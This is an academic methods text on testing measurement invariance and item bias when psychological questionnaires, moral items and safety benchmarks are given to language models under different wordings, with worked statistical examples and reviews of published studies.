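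|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 (the other 7 had no valid solution) |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

On work engagement, Nemotron 3 Super scored 0.856, which passes the usual threshold for fair similarity. But the score was within the range expected by chance, since roughly one in twenty or more of its shuffled solutions matched the human structure equally well.

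The paper attributes the high chance level for work engagement to the number of items and factors. But the work performance questionnaire has a chance level half as high, even though it is almost the same length and also has three factors. A better explanation is that a strong general factor dominates people's answers to the other three questionnaires. If nearly every item loads positively on the same factor, swapping the items' labels changes little. Many moral questionnaires may have the same problem, since models that condemn one act often condemn others.

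Items meant to measure two different latent variables can also group together as if they measured one. The same study counted two subscales as indistinct when items from different subscales correlated more than 85% as strongly as items from the same subscale. This was true of 67% of the subscale pairs in the simulated data and 33% in the human data.

A study of rewording can use the same shuffling test on the loadings from two wordings. Congruence can easily exceed chance, so researchers also need to estimate how high it could realistically get. They can do this by giving the original wording twice and comparing the two sets of loadings.

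### Human structures often fail in models

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 60-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main experiments, each model played 100 personas. No prompt made a model's answers group into the five blocks of items, one for each trait, that appear in people's answers.

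The confirmatory results are harder to interpret. The full five-factor model had a CFI between 0.24 and 0.58 in the language models, but only 0.71 in people, who had answered a different Big Five questionnaire. When the researchers tested each trait separately with a single factor, the fit for GPT-4 was about as good as for people (0.74 to 0.78, compared with 0.79). Splitting each trait into three sub-factors raised the human figure to 0.90 but lowered GPT-4's to between 0.50 and 0.55. That drop is odd, because three freely correlated sub-factors can reproduce anything a single factor can. The sub-factors may have been uncorrelated, or the estimates may have been unreliable. The missing blocks are therefore clearer evidence of a different structure than the fit indices.

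Repeated answers from a single model show even less structure. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) collected answers to two questionnaires from 365 people in the UK, and about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models run at randomly chosen temperatures. One questionnaire covered six personality traits and the other covered "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

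GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some items every time, which ruled out factor analysis. On the dark-trait questionnaire, the other two models' items shared too little variance for factor analysis. On the six-trait questionnaire, the expected pattern fitted the human data only moderately (CFI 0.75, RMSEA 0.07, SRMR 0.08). GPT-3.5's solution contained impossible correlations above 1, and GPT-4's analysis never reached a solution. In exploratory analyses, the first factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. A tendency to choose high numbers regardless of an item's content would produce this result, because recoding the reverse-keyed items makes their scores fall as the other items' scores rise.

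A researcher who looked only at scale scores could have misread both models' results. GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than people on sadistic cruelty, which might have seemed alarming, but its scores on all four dark traits correlated positively with its scores on honesty and humility, at about 0.4. In people, these correlations were between −0.33 and −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were negative, as theory predicts, so the researcher might have called the questionnaires valid for GPT-4, even though its items did not form sensible groups.

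Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare the loading of a single item in people and in GPT-4 in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. The item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness in people. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, below the 0.3 they require for an item to count as part of a factor. So the factor explained 36% of the variance in people's answers to the item and 6% in GPT-4's.

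Treating repeated runs as respondents gives poor estimates of loadings, so these results are weak evidence about whether different models vary along human-like dimensions. Results with personas are more favourable. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* often found configural invariance between people and newer models imitating them, though sometimes only after removing items.

### When there are fewer models than items

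A 30-item questionnaire in two wordings gives 60 scores per model. With 30 models, those scores can vary in at most 29 independent directions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse and ordinary maximum-likelihood factor analysis can't be used. Even with somewhat more models than scores, *χ*² tends to be too large and CFI too low. Researchers can reduce the number of quantities they estimate in several ways.

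Researchers can test one latent variable at a time. For example, six items about harm, each in two wordings, give 12 scores per model. Analyzing these is feasible with 50 to 100 models, although the estimates will be imprecise. This checks whether the six items still group together after rewording, but it can't show that one of them now reflects a different latent variable.

The analysis can also be done in two stages. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated one score per benchmark for each model, then factor-analysed the eight scores instead of more than 5,000 items. They show that estimating each benchmark separately loses no information about its items, provided that no item depends on more than one benchmark's latent ability. That condition is a serious drawback in a configural test, because it means assuming part of the grouping being tested.

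Prior distributions can also stabilise estimates by pulling extreme values towards typical ones. The same researchers split their models into two halves, selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination (the IRT counterpart of a loading) in one half, and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. The items kept 28% of their discrimination on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench without priors, compared with 68% and 76% with priors. High loadings in a small sample are often partly due to chance, so a loading may drop under a new wording even if the rewording had no effect.

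Researchers can also choose the number of latent dimensions by how well each solution predicts language models left out of the fitting. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried one to four dimensions on 134 language models and 5,055 items. Prediction of left-out models improved by 14,718 log-likelihood units with the second dimension, 6,794 with the third and 2,286 with the fourth. AIC, which penalises extra parameters, also improved up to four dimensions, at which point the statistical model had about 25,000 parameters. BIC, which penalises them more heavily, was best with two. Parallel analysis of the individual items gave an upper limit of 22, which the researchers consider too high because the method overcounts when there are far fewer language models than items.

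### How many latent variables lie behind safety behaviour

In the two-stage analysis of eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted badly (RMSEA = 0.32). Two factors explained 69% (CFI = 0.88), and three explained 77% (CFI = 0.97).

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks grade answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models acting as judges |
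| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard when they answer harmless requests that look dangerous. These scores correlated at about −0.7 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so a model that refuses more requests of every kind scores higher on those two benchmarks and lower on OR-Bench-Hard. Averaging all eight scores would hide this trade-off.

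RMSEA never reached an acceptable level, and a second version of parallel analysis kept two factors rather than three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore treat "at least two factors" as the robust conclusion and caution that the factor names only summarise the loadings.

The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker than the CFI suggests. The truthfulness and contextual harm factors are each measured mainly by two benchmarks, so each depends heavily on a single correlation (0.58 for contextual harm). TruthfulQA also correlates at −0.56 with AHB, a set of harmful requests in disguised styles. Since the truthfulness and refusal strictness factors are nearly uncorrelated, at least one of TruthfulQA and AHB probably reflects both factors.

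The factors also separate the benchmarks by grading method. All four refusal benchmarks use language-model judges, and only the two contextual-harm benchmarks use phrase matching. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, so its grading method may explain its link to Health-ORSC better than any shared context does. Researchers could check this by grading the same answers with both methods and repeating the analysis.

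Other safety studies have found different numbers of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues found a single dimension in the multilingual benchmark MultiJail, while Stewart and colleagues rejected a single dimension for HarmBench alone. These results can all be correct. MultiJail contains only dangerous requests, so it can't reveal a separate dimension for truthfulness or for refusing harmless requests. The studies also use different criteria, and a first dimension can dominate a benchmark even when a sensitive test detects smaller ones. Because dimensions describe differences between models, a sample of models that differ mainly in how much safety training they received may show one dimension where a more varied sample shows several.

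A study of rewording should therefore determine the number of latent variables for its own items and models, instead of taking it from another benchmark. If a paraphrase raises the number from one to two, the total score no longer means the same thing, even if its average is unchanged.

### Is factor fit informative at all?

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, argue that testing factor fit and invariance in simulated personalities is "both trivial and irrelevant". They note that human data often fail these tests too, citing studies in which CFI for extraversion and openness was generally below 0.90 across countries, and in which a widely used personality questionnaire reached only configural invariance across cultural groups. To pass, simulated people would therefore have to resemble real people more closely than human populations resemble one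 another. A test that every current model fails also can't show whether models are improving. Bai and colleagues instead compare how simulated and real personality traits change with age.

This is a reasonable objection to using a strict pass or fail to judge how realistic simulated people are. It is much weaker when the same models answer two wordings of the same items, because the standard of comparison is then the models' own answers to the original wording. Nobody needs to assume that the items group for models as they do for people. A set of moral items could group in a way never seen in people and still pass, as long as it grouped that way under both wordings. Failures among human groups also cast doubt on comparisons between those groups, so they don't make a model's failure harmless.

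The objection does apply to fixed cutoffs. A questionnaire written for people may fit models poorly in every wording, and a low CFI would then not show whether rewording had any effect. To separate the two problems, researchers can fit the same pattern to two runs of the original wording. If these fit as badly as the original and the paraphrase do, the pattern itself is wrong for these models, but if only the paraphrase fits badly, the rewording is the likely cause. Researchers should also report congruence alongside the pass or fail, so that later studies can see whether newer models come closer to passing.

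### What researchers can still claim after a failure

The right response to a failed test depends on how it failed.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit in every wording | The expected pattern doesn't describe these models | Look for a new pattern in half of the model families and test it in the other half |
| Good fit in the original wording only | The rewording changed the grouping or introduced a habit of answering | Examine the largest residual correlations |
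| No valid solution | Too few models, too little variation or a badly wrong pattern | Treat the result as inconclusive and simplify the analysis |

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly treats a collapsed factor structure as a strong sign that configural invariance may fail, but not as a formal test of invariance.

If only one or two items cause the problem, researchers can drop them and continue with the rest, as long as they report which ones they dropped and check the shorter set on other models. If they choose items until the fit looks good and then report that fit as a test, almost any questionnaire would pass.

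When no usable set of items remains, researchers can't compare latent averages across wordings. They can report results for individual items, such as "the paraphrase lowered the average rating of this act by one point" or "these three models reversed their verdict". If they test the prediction directly, they can also use the total score within one wording to predict something else, such as how often a model breaks a rule in a simulated workplace.

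## Testing for equal loadings and equal intercepts

If the items group the same way under both wordings, researchers test whether the loadings are equal, then whether the intercepts are.

### The nested tests, step by step

Suppose language models rate how wrong four acts are, from 1 (not wrong) to 7 (extremely wrong):

1. walking past a neighbour who has slipped on the ice
2. mocking a colleague's stammer
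3. leaving a dog in a hot car
4. ignoring a patient's call bell

In the original wording the narrator performs the action ("I left my dog in a hot car"), and in the third-person wording someone else does ("Someone left their dog in a hot car"). Human reviewers have agreed that this change shouldn't affect the ratings. The ratings of all four items depend on one latent variable, concern for harm.

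The simplest version of the test has two unrelated groups of models, one for each wording. Each group has four average scores, four variances and six covariances, so the two groups together have 28 observed numbers. The degrees of freedom are 28 minus the number of quantities the factor model estimates.

| Level | Estimated quantities | Total | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 8 loadings, 8 intercepts, 8 error variances | 24 | 4 |
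| Metric | 4 loadings, 8 intercepts, 8 error variances, 1 latent variance | 21 | 7 |
| Scalar | 4 loadings, 4 intercepts, 8 error variances, 1 latent variance, 1 latent mean | 18 | 10 |

At the configural level, researchers set the latent mean to 0 and the latent variance to 1 in both groups. Equal loadings give the groups a common unit, so the second group's latent variance can differ from 1. Equal intercepts give them a common zero, so the second group's latent mean can differ from 0. With four items and one latent variable, each step removes four free parameters and adds one, a gain of three degrees of freedom. In general, the gain at each step is the number of items minus the number of latent variables.

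The tests can detect only changes that are uneven across items. If the third-person wording halved all four loadings, the metric model would still fit perfectly, because a latent variance of 0.25 in the second group would account for the change.

If the loadings are equal, chi-square should rise by about 3 between the configural and metric levels, and by more than 7.8 in only 5% of samples. The same applies to equal intercepts at the next step.

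### When the same models answer both wordings

When the same language models answer both wordings, the factor model uses eight scores per language model. These scores give 8 averages and 36 variances and covariances, or 44 numbers. The configural model estimates 29 quantities: 8 loadings, 8 intercepts, 8 error variances, 4 error covariances and the correlation between the two latent variables. This leaves 15 degrees of freedom. The metric model has 18 and the scalar model has 21.

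The four error covariances link each item to its own rewording, which allows for a language model being unusually strict about dogs in both versions. Psychologists include the same kind of covariance when they question people repeatedly. *Factor structure and longitudinal measurement invariance of the K6*, which tested a short distress questionnaire on older people in China, put two survey years into one factor model and let the errors of matching items covary. *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale* did the same across four occasions. Without these covariances, even the configural model can fit badly when the items are grouped correctly.

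Giving both wordings to the same models also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose every loading is 0.8, every error variance is 0.36, and the new wording lowers one intercept by 0.3 points. With two separate groups of 50 unrelated models, the test of equal intercepts would detect the shift only about 40% of the time. If the same 50 models answered both wordings and each item's errors correlated at 0.8 across the two wordings, the test would detect it about 99% of the time. These are large-sample approximations, and both percentages would be lower if the models were related.

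### A failure of metric invariance

Suppose the loading of the stammer item falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in the third-person wording. Two models that are two standard deviations apart in concern for harm differ by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points on the original item, but only 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points on the reworded one. The gap between their four-item averages shrinks from 1.6 to 1.3. A researcher who compared only these averages might conclude that models agree more about harm when the narrator isn't to blame, even though the latent gap has not changed.

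With a latent variance of 1, every pair of items in the original wording has a covariance of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In the third-person wording, the three pairs that include the stammer item drop to 0.16 and the other three stay at 0.64. If the models had really become more alike, all six covariances would have fallen in the same proportion.

A loading can fall because the new wording brings in another consideration, or because nearly every model now answers 7. Researchers should look at the distribution of ratings before choosing an explanation. If they let this item's loading differ between wordings, they should let its intercept differ too. When the loadings differ, the gap between the intercepts depends on where the latent variable's zero is set, so testing whether the intercepts are equal has little meaning.

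### A failure of scalar invariance

Suppose all the loadings stay at 0.8 and the models' average latent standing is 0 under both wordings. The intercepts are then the expected average ratings.

| Item | Original | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Stammer | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Dog | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Call bell | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Scale mean | 4.85 | 4.55 |

The scale mean drops by 0.3 points because scores on the dog item fall, while the latent variable stays the same. Readers may assume that "someone" was away for less time. A researcher who assumed equal intercepts would divide the drop by the average loading of 0.8 and wrongly infer that concern for harm had fallen by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations.

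The scalar test detects this shift, which the metric test misses. Under the scalar model, item averages can change only if the latent mean does, and a fall of 0.375 in the latent mean would lower every item by 0.3 points. But three items didn't move and the fourth fell by 1.2 points. If all four had fallen by 0.3, the scalar model would have fitted perfectly, whether the language models or the wording had become more lenient.

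The shift doesn't affect comparisons between models within one wording, since it lowers every model's score equally.

### How much worse may the fit get?

In large samples, the chi-square test detects even trivial differences, so researchers usually also check how much the fit indices change. The most common limits for these changes come from simulations that Fang Fang Chen published in 2007. *Who plays a more crucial role in adolescent well‐being*, for example, applied them to a well-being scale that teenagers answered three times. Chen also proposed stricter limits for small samples. In 2014, Leslie Rutkowski and Dubravka Svetina suggested a looser limit for equal loadings in surveys with ten or more groups.

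| Largest acceptable change | Equal loadings | Equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, over 300 respondents | CFI −0.010, RMSEA +0.015, SRMR +0.030 | CFI −0.010, RMSEA +0.015, SRMR +0.010 |
| Chen, 300 or fewer | CFI −0.005, RMSEA +0.010, SRMR +0.025 | CFI −0.005, RMSEA +0.010, SRMR +0.005 |
| Rutkowski and Svetina, many groups | CFI −0.020, RMSEA +0.030 | CFI −0.010, RMSEA +0.010 |

Researchers often apply these limits to settings that the original simulations did not cover. *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale* used a CFI change of 0.02 as its main criterion for 543 people divided by age, sex and education, a very different setting from a survey of many countries. Readers should check which limit a study used and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results.

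With few language models, these limits can raise false alarms. In the four-item example with 50 language models per wording, the baseline model's excess chi-square (the denominator of CFI) is about 200, so a CFI change of 0.010 corresponds to a change of 2 in excess chi-square. If the configural model fits no better than expected by chance, a rise in chi-square of just over 5 exceeds the limit. Even if the loadings were exactly equal, chi-square would rise that much about 17% of the time. With 500 language models per wording, the rise would have to exceed 23, which would almost never happen by chance. Chen's stricter limits for small samples would raise still more false alarms.

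Related models make the problem worse because the fit indices then fluctuate as they would in a much smaller sample, which the usual formulas don't account for. Researchers can set a better limit by simulating data with equal loadings and intercepts, using the study's own number of models and family structure, and finding the change in fit that only 5% of the simulations exceed. They should also report the size of each difference in loadings and intercepts, because a non-significant result from 30 models may only mean that the test was weak.

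### Coarse ratings and yes/no answers

For ratings with only a few categories, thresholds on an underlying continuous tendency replace intercepts. A model might answer "somewhat wrong" when the tendency is between −0.5 and 0.8 and "very wrong" above 0.8. The scalar test then requires equal loadings and thresholds across wordings. If a rewording moves the upper threshold to 1.2, models will answer "very wrong" less often, even if they judge the act just as harshly.

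Comparing groups on ordinal answers sometimes requires more than equal thresholds, which *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* treats as the usual standard. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show in *Does strict invariance matter?* that comparing raw averages of ordinal items also requires equal error variances. With yes/no items, even comparing latent means requires them.

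For example, suppose a model answers "yes" when its tendency exceeds −1, its expected tendency is 0, and the error has a standard deviation of 1. It then answers "yes" 84% of the time. If a rewording only makes its answers noisier, raising the standard deviation to 1.5, that falls to 75%, even though the threshold, the loading and the latent standing are unchanged. With three or more categories, the spread of answers across them helps to separate noise from a shift, but a yes/no item gives only one percentage, which is not enough to separate the two.

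In simulations, Tse and colleagues gave two groups the same latent mean but made up to three of ten items noisier in one group. Comparing raw averages at the 5% significance level produced a false difference in up to 19.5% of samples. Of 31 published studies they reviewed, 18 did not test whether error variances were equal.

This matters for refusals and yes/no verdicts from language models, since a rewording can easily make answers less consistent. Some estimation methods, including most IRT software, fix the error variance at the same value in every condition without testing whether it is equal, so any difference in noise shows up as a difference in loadings or thresholds. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking each question many times and analysing the share of "yes" answers as a nearly continuous score. But if that share is close to 0% or 100%, it has little room to vary, and loadings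 will fall.

### Partial invariance

When only a few items shift, researchers can let those items have different loadings or intercepts and keep the rest equal, which is called partial invariance. In the example, freeing the dog item's intercept leaves 9 degrees of freedom, and the three remaining items give the correct estimate of no change in the latent mean.

But the data alone don't show that the dog item shifted. A researcher who used it as the only anchor would attribute its whole drop to the models and estimate that their concern for harm fell by 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 standard deviations. The other three intercepts would then need to have risen by 1.2 points each. This explanation predicts exactly the same averages. The reason to prefer the explanation that only the dog item shifted is the assumption that one shift is more likely than three equal ones.

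The choice of anchors also matters in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Zheng, 2026), which examines a four-item measure of authoritarianism based on which qualities people value in children, such as obedience or independence. Black Americans score higher than white Americans on this scale. When Zheng let some items work differently in the two groups and used the others as anchors, the gap shrank but didn't disappear, and the relationship between authoritarianism and policy attitudes became stronger.

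Zheng also simulated eight items, four of which had shifted thresholds, and compared three methods: using the other four items as anchors, taking simple averages, and fitting a model that assumed full invariance. This comparison favours the anchor method because Zheng knew in advance which items were unshifted. With a real four-item scale, a single wrong anchor can change the answer, as the dog item does. For yes/no items, Tse and colleagues' result implies that the anchors' error variances must also be equal.

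### Many conditions at once

Twenty paraphrases make 190 pairs, and searching each pair for shifted items would produce many false alarms. In 2014, Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén proposed the alignment method for such cases. It first fits the configural model, then chooses the latent means and variances that minimize the total difference in loadings and intercepts between conditions. The total is roughly the sum of the square roots of the absolute differences, so the method favours a few large differences over many small ones.

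Bayesian approximate invariance instead allows every loading and intercept to differ slightly. The analyst sets a prior distribution for the differences, such as a normal distribution with a variance of 0.01, which puts about 95% of them between −0.2 and 0.2. This prior penalises squared differences, so it favours many small differences over one large one.

The two methods would give different results for the example. The table compares three possible changes in the latent mean and shows the intercept differences that would remain under each.

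| Latent change | Differences left over | Sum of squares | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, −1.2, 0 | 1.44 | 1.10 |
| −0.375 | 0.3, 0.3, −0.9, 0.3 | 1.08 | 2.59 |
| −1.5 | 1.2, 1.2, 0, 1.2 | 4.32 | 3.29 |

The sum of square roots is lowest with no latent change, so alignment would attribute the whole drop to the dog item. The sum of squares is lowest at a latent change of −0.375, and with plenty of data the Bayesian method would give an estimate close to that. Alignment suits a set of paraphrases in which an occasional item goes wrong, while the Bayesian method suits translations in which every item shifts a little, up or down. Four items are too few to show which assumption is right.

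Both methods usually treat the conditions as separate groups of respondents. When the same models answer all 20 paraphrases, the standard errors will be wrong unless the analysis accounts for the repeated answers.

In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed answers from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions to 12 items about how much they trusted scientists. Equal loadings held but equal intercepts did not, and a partial-invariance model failed to converge. Alignment gave usable results for only two of the four latent variables. The new ranking of countries correlated at 0.971 with the original, although 62 of the 68 changed position, by a median of three places.

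Alignment caused little of that movement. Dropping the two unusable latent variables without aligning anything also moved 62 countries, by a median of three places. Aligning the remaining two variables moved only 36 countries, by a median of one place. The choice of items therefore mattered more than the correction for non-invariance, and a study of language models should report the two effects separately.

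### Tests of simulated people

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* reports the fullest series of tests with a language model. It had GPT-4o-mini play about 300 British adults per study and compared their answers with those of similar numbers of real people. The table shows CFI at each level of invariance.

| Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of climate change | 0.894 | 0.853 | 0.762 |
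| Confidence with computers | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.906 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.961 |
| Anxiety about AI | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.949 |

The study rejected all levels of invariance for the climate questionnaire and concluded that the last two questionnaires reached scalar invariance. For the shame questionnaire, this conclusion depended on the choice of criterion. At the scalar step, CFI fell by 0.011, just over the limit of 0.010, and chi-square rose by about 36 for 6 degrees of freedom, so a significance test would very probably have rejected scalar invariance.

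The two questionnaires that passed were the ones the researchers had developed from simulated answers. The researchers suggest that such scales may transfer better to people than human scales do to models. The new scales were also shorter, with 9 and 13 items compared with 15 and 25, which could explain why they passed. Two scales of each kind are too few to separate these explanations.

On both questionnaires that passed the test of scalar invariance, the distributions of simulated scores still differed significantly from those of real people, and the test of equal error variances failed badly, with a CFI of 0.390 for the anxiety questionnaire. The study used three wordings of its instructions but averaged the answers across them before analysing the data, which removed the differences that a test of rewording would need.

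In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma used four newer models: Gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek V4-Flash. They gave each model information about real people, ranging from demographics to a rich set of earlier survey answers, and had it fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. They then tested invariance between the people and their simulated twins.

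They used networks instead of a factor model. Items are the nodes, and a link between two items shows how strongly they are related after accounting for all the others. Configural invariance means the items form the same clusters in both networks. An item's network loading is the total strength of its links within its cluster, and metric invariance means these loadings are equal in both networks.

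On a 44-item questionnaire, Gemma produced the expected five clusters whatever information it received. The other models often matched people only after the researchers removed some items, including, in one case, all the agreeableness items for Qwen's twins. No comparison between people and twins reached metric invariance. More than half the items had significantly different loadings, which were often stronger in the twins. This fits other studies in which simulated respondents answered more coherently than people. On a 60-item questionnaire with 702 people, nearly every comparison reached partial configural invariance. All of them reached partial metric invariance, with different loadings on fewer than half the items, but none reached full metric invariance. The human answers to this questionnaire did not form five clean clusters, so the expected pattern was a doubtful standard.

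More detailed information about each person made the twins' answers more accurate but did not produce full metric invariance. A twin can therefore predict a person's score fairly well even when the items relate to one another differently in the two groups.

Zhang and Ma did not test intercepts. They argue that twins' answers vary too little, which would make scalar invariance fail for mechanical reasons. Their argument is only partly right. If a model simulates people whose traits vary less, only the latent variance falls, and the scalar test allows for that. But if the model pulls every answer towards the middle of the scale, an intercept of 6 falls and an intercept of 2 rises. Scalar invariance would then fail, as it should, because the twins are using the rating scale differently. Failure is also not inevitable, since the two questionnaires that passed with GPT-4o-mini did so despite large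 differences in score variance.

### How close anyone has come with moral items

All these tests compare people with simulations of people, and no known study has run them on moral items under two wordings. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) come close in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models about up to 105 short stories in six languages, and asked each question in two opposite wordings, such as whether an act was wrong and whether it was right.

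For each model and language, the researchers calculated a profile of judgments across the stories. Profiles of the same model in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two different models in the same language. A correlation can't detect a uniform shift, because it stays the same if every story's score falls by 0.2. So the researchers also measured the average absolute difference between scores, which was 0.10 for the same model and 0.15 for different ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither measure can separate a change in the model from a change in the items, and eight models are too few to estimate loadings.

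Their results also show how a scoring rule can create a false failure of invariance. After a negative question such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", the opening "yes" or "no" contradicted the rest of the model's sentence in 31% of replies, compared with 3% after a plain question. The profiles based on full sentences barely changed. A researcher who scored only the first word would find large shifts in many items and might wrongly attribute them to the models' values.

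*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* separates two kinds of change that resemble the metric and scalar failures. It fits a regression that uses the moral considerations in a dilemma to predict whether a model's verdict is harsh. If the coefficients change order between languages, the model has changed its priorities, and if only the intercept changes, it has become harsher or more lenient overall. This method has the advantage of working with a single model. But equal coefficients would not establish equal loadings, because the coefficients describe how one model weighs considerations across dilemmas, while loadings describe how strongly each item reflects differences between models.

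Questionnaires probably need these tests more than concrete decisions do. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, scores on Schwartz's 40-item value questionnaire had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 9.3% across five versions of the prompt, compared with 2.5% for decisions in realistic scenarios.

### Does comparing averages require scalar invariance?

Many psychologists treat scalar invariance as a condition for comparing averages, but large surveys rarely meet it. Welzel and colleagues started a dispute among survey researchers by claiming that the problem is overstated, and the dispute has since spread to cross-cultural psychology. In 2025, Kusano, Napier and Jost argued in *The Mismeasure of Culture* that measurement invariance is "rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology". Sterner and Goretzko replied in 2026 that ignoring non-invariance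 affects whether scores are comparable, as Yang and Ma report.

Some statisticians object to requiring scalar invariance, which means that, after allowing for the loadings, every item shows the same difference between two groups. Researchers in other fields don't demand this. A drug can have a meaningful average effect even if it helps some patients more than others, and a set of items can likewise have a meaningful average difference even if the difference varies by item. On this view, the average over a fixed questionnaire is what the researcher has chosen to measure. Partial invariance then has a drawback, because it drops items from the comparison and may drop different ones for different pairs of groups. If an item shifts because two countries really differ on that aspect of the trait, removing it makes the measure worse.

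The other side replies that readers take a lower score on the four acts to mean less concern for harm in general, and expect the difference to hold for other acts. But in the example, replacing the dog item with one like the other three would make the difference disappear.

The objection about removing real differences is weaker for rewordings than for countries. Two countries may differ on one aspect of a value, and a statistical test can't show whether that difference belongs in the comparison. The study includes a rewording only after reviewers agree that it should not affect the judgment. An isolated drop of 1.2 points on the dog item is therefore either an effect of wording or a sign that the reviewers missed something, and not evidence that the models give less weight to harm.

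The critics are right that some claims don't need invariance. If a company will use exactly these four questions in the third person, the drop of 0.3 points describes how the model will answer them, whatever its cause. The same applies when a model refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests less often after they are paraphrased. A researcher needs scalar invariance, at least for enough anchor items, to attribute the difference to a latent value or to predict answers to new questions.

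The critics are also right that no statistical method can determine which comparison is correct once invariance fails. Estimates for the four-item example range from no change to a fall of 1.5 standard deviations, depending on which intercepts the analyst assumes are stable. Researchers should report the latent difference under each assumption they consider plausible. If the difference is close to zero under one assumption and −0.375 under another, they have not established that the models' concern for harm changed.

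## Finding the individual items that shift

A failed test of equal loadings or intercepts shows that some items work differently under the new wording, but not necessarily which ones. To find them, researchers test each item for differential item functioning (DIF), comparing respondents who have the same level of the latent trait. Psychometricians developed most DIF methods for exam questions marked right or wrong, but the methods also suit moral verdicts and refusals that have only two outcomes.

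### Item response curves

The straight-line factor model describes yes/no answers poorly, because it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Item response theory (IRT) uses an S-shaped curve instead. In the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model, the probability that respondent *j* calls the act in item *i* acceptable is

$$P(x_{ij}=1\mid\theta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

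Here *θ* is how permissive the respondent is, and *b* is the item's location, the latent standing at which both answers are equally likely. Exam researchers call *b* the difficulty. An act that only very permissive models accept has a high *b*. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a*, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

$$P(x_{ij}=1\mid\theta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

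The discrimination *a* corresponds to a loading. Since *a*(*θ* − *b*) equals *aθ* − *ab*, the term −*ab* corresponds to an intercept.

*a*(*θ* − *b*) is the log-odds of answering "acceptable", measured in logits. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 and a location of 0.5, and a model's standing is 1. The log-odds are 0.5, so the model answers "acceptable" 62% of the time. If a rewording raises the location to 1.5, the rate falls to 38%, although the model is equally permissive. A change in location alone, which moves every respondent's log-odds by the same amount, is called uniform DIF, and a change in discrimination is called non-uniform DIF.

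### The Mantel-Haenszel method

The Mantel-Haenszel method needs no fitted curve. In an invented example, a researcher runs 120 model configurations on a moral questionnaire and gives a random half of them a reworded version of one dilemma. The steps are as follows:

1. Score every configuration's permissiveness on the questionnaire, and sort the configurations into bands with similar scores.
2. In each band, count the "acceptable" and other answers under each wording.
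3. Combine the bands into one odds ratio.
4. Test whether the odds ratio differs from 1, and judge its size.

Here there are three bands, each with 20 configurations per wording.

| Band | "Acceptable", original | "Acceptable", rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Least permissive | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Middle | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Most permissive | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

In band *k*, let *A* and *B* be the numbers of "acceptable" and other answers to the original, *C* and *D* the same numbers for the rewording, and *T* the total. The common odds ratio is

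$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_k A_kD_k/T_k}{\sum_k B_kC_k/T_k}=\frac{3.2+3.9+3.2}{1.2+1.4+1.2}=2.71$$

Among similarly permissive configurations, the odds of an "acceptable" answer are therefore 2.71 times as high with the original wording.

If the wording made no difference, the "acceptable" answers in each band would split evenly between the two halves, apart from chance. The original would then receive an expected 6, 9.5 and 14 of them, or 29.5 in total, but it received 36. The variance of the count in a band is

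$$\mathrm{Var}(A_k)=\frac{n_{O}\,n_{R}\,m_1\,m_0}{T_k^2\,(T_k-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of configurations given the original (*O*) or the rewording (*R*), and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of "acceptable" and other answers. The three variances are 2.15, 2.56 and 2.15, which add up to 6.87. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|36-29.5|-0.5)^2}{6.87}=5.24$$

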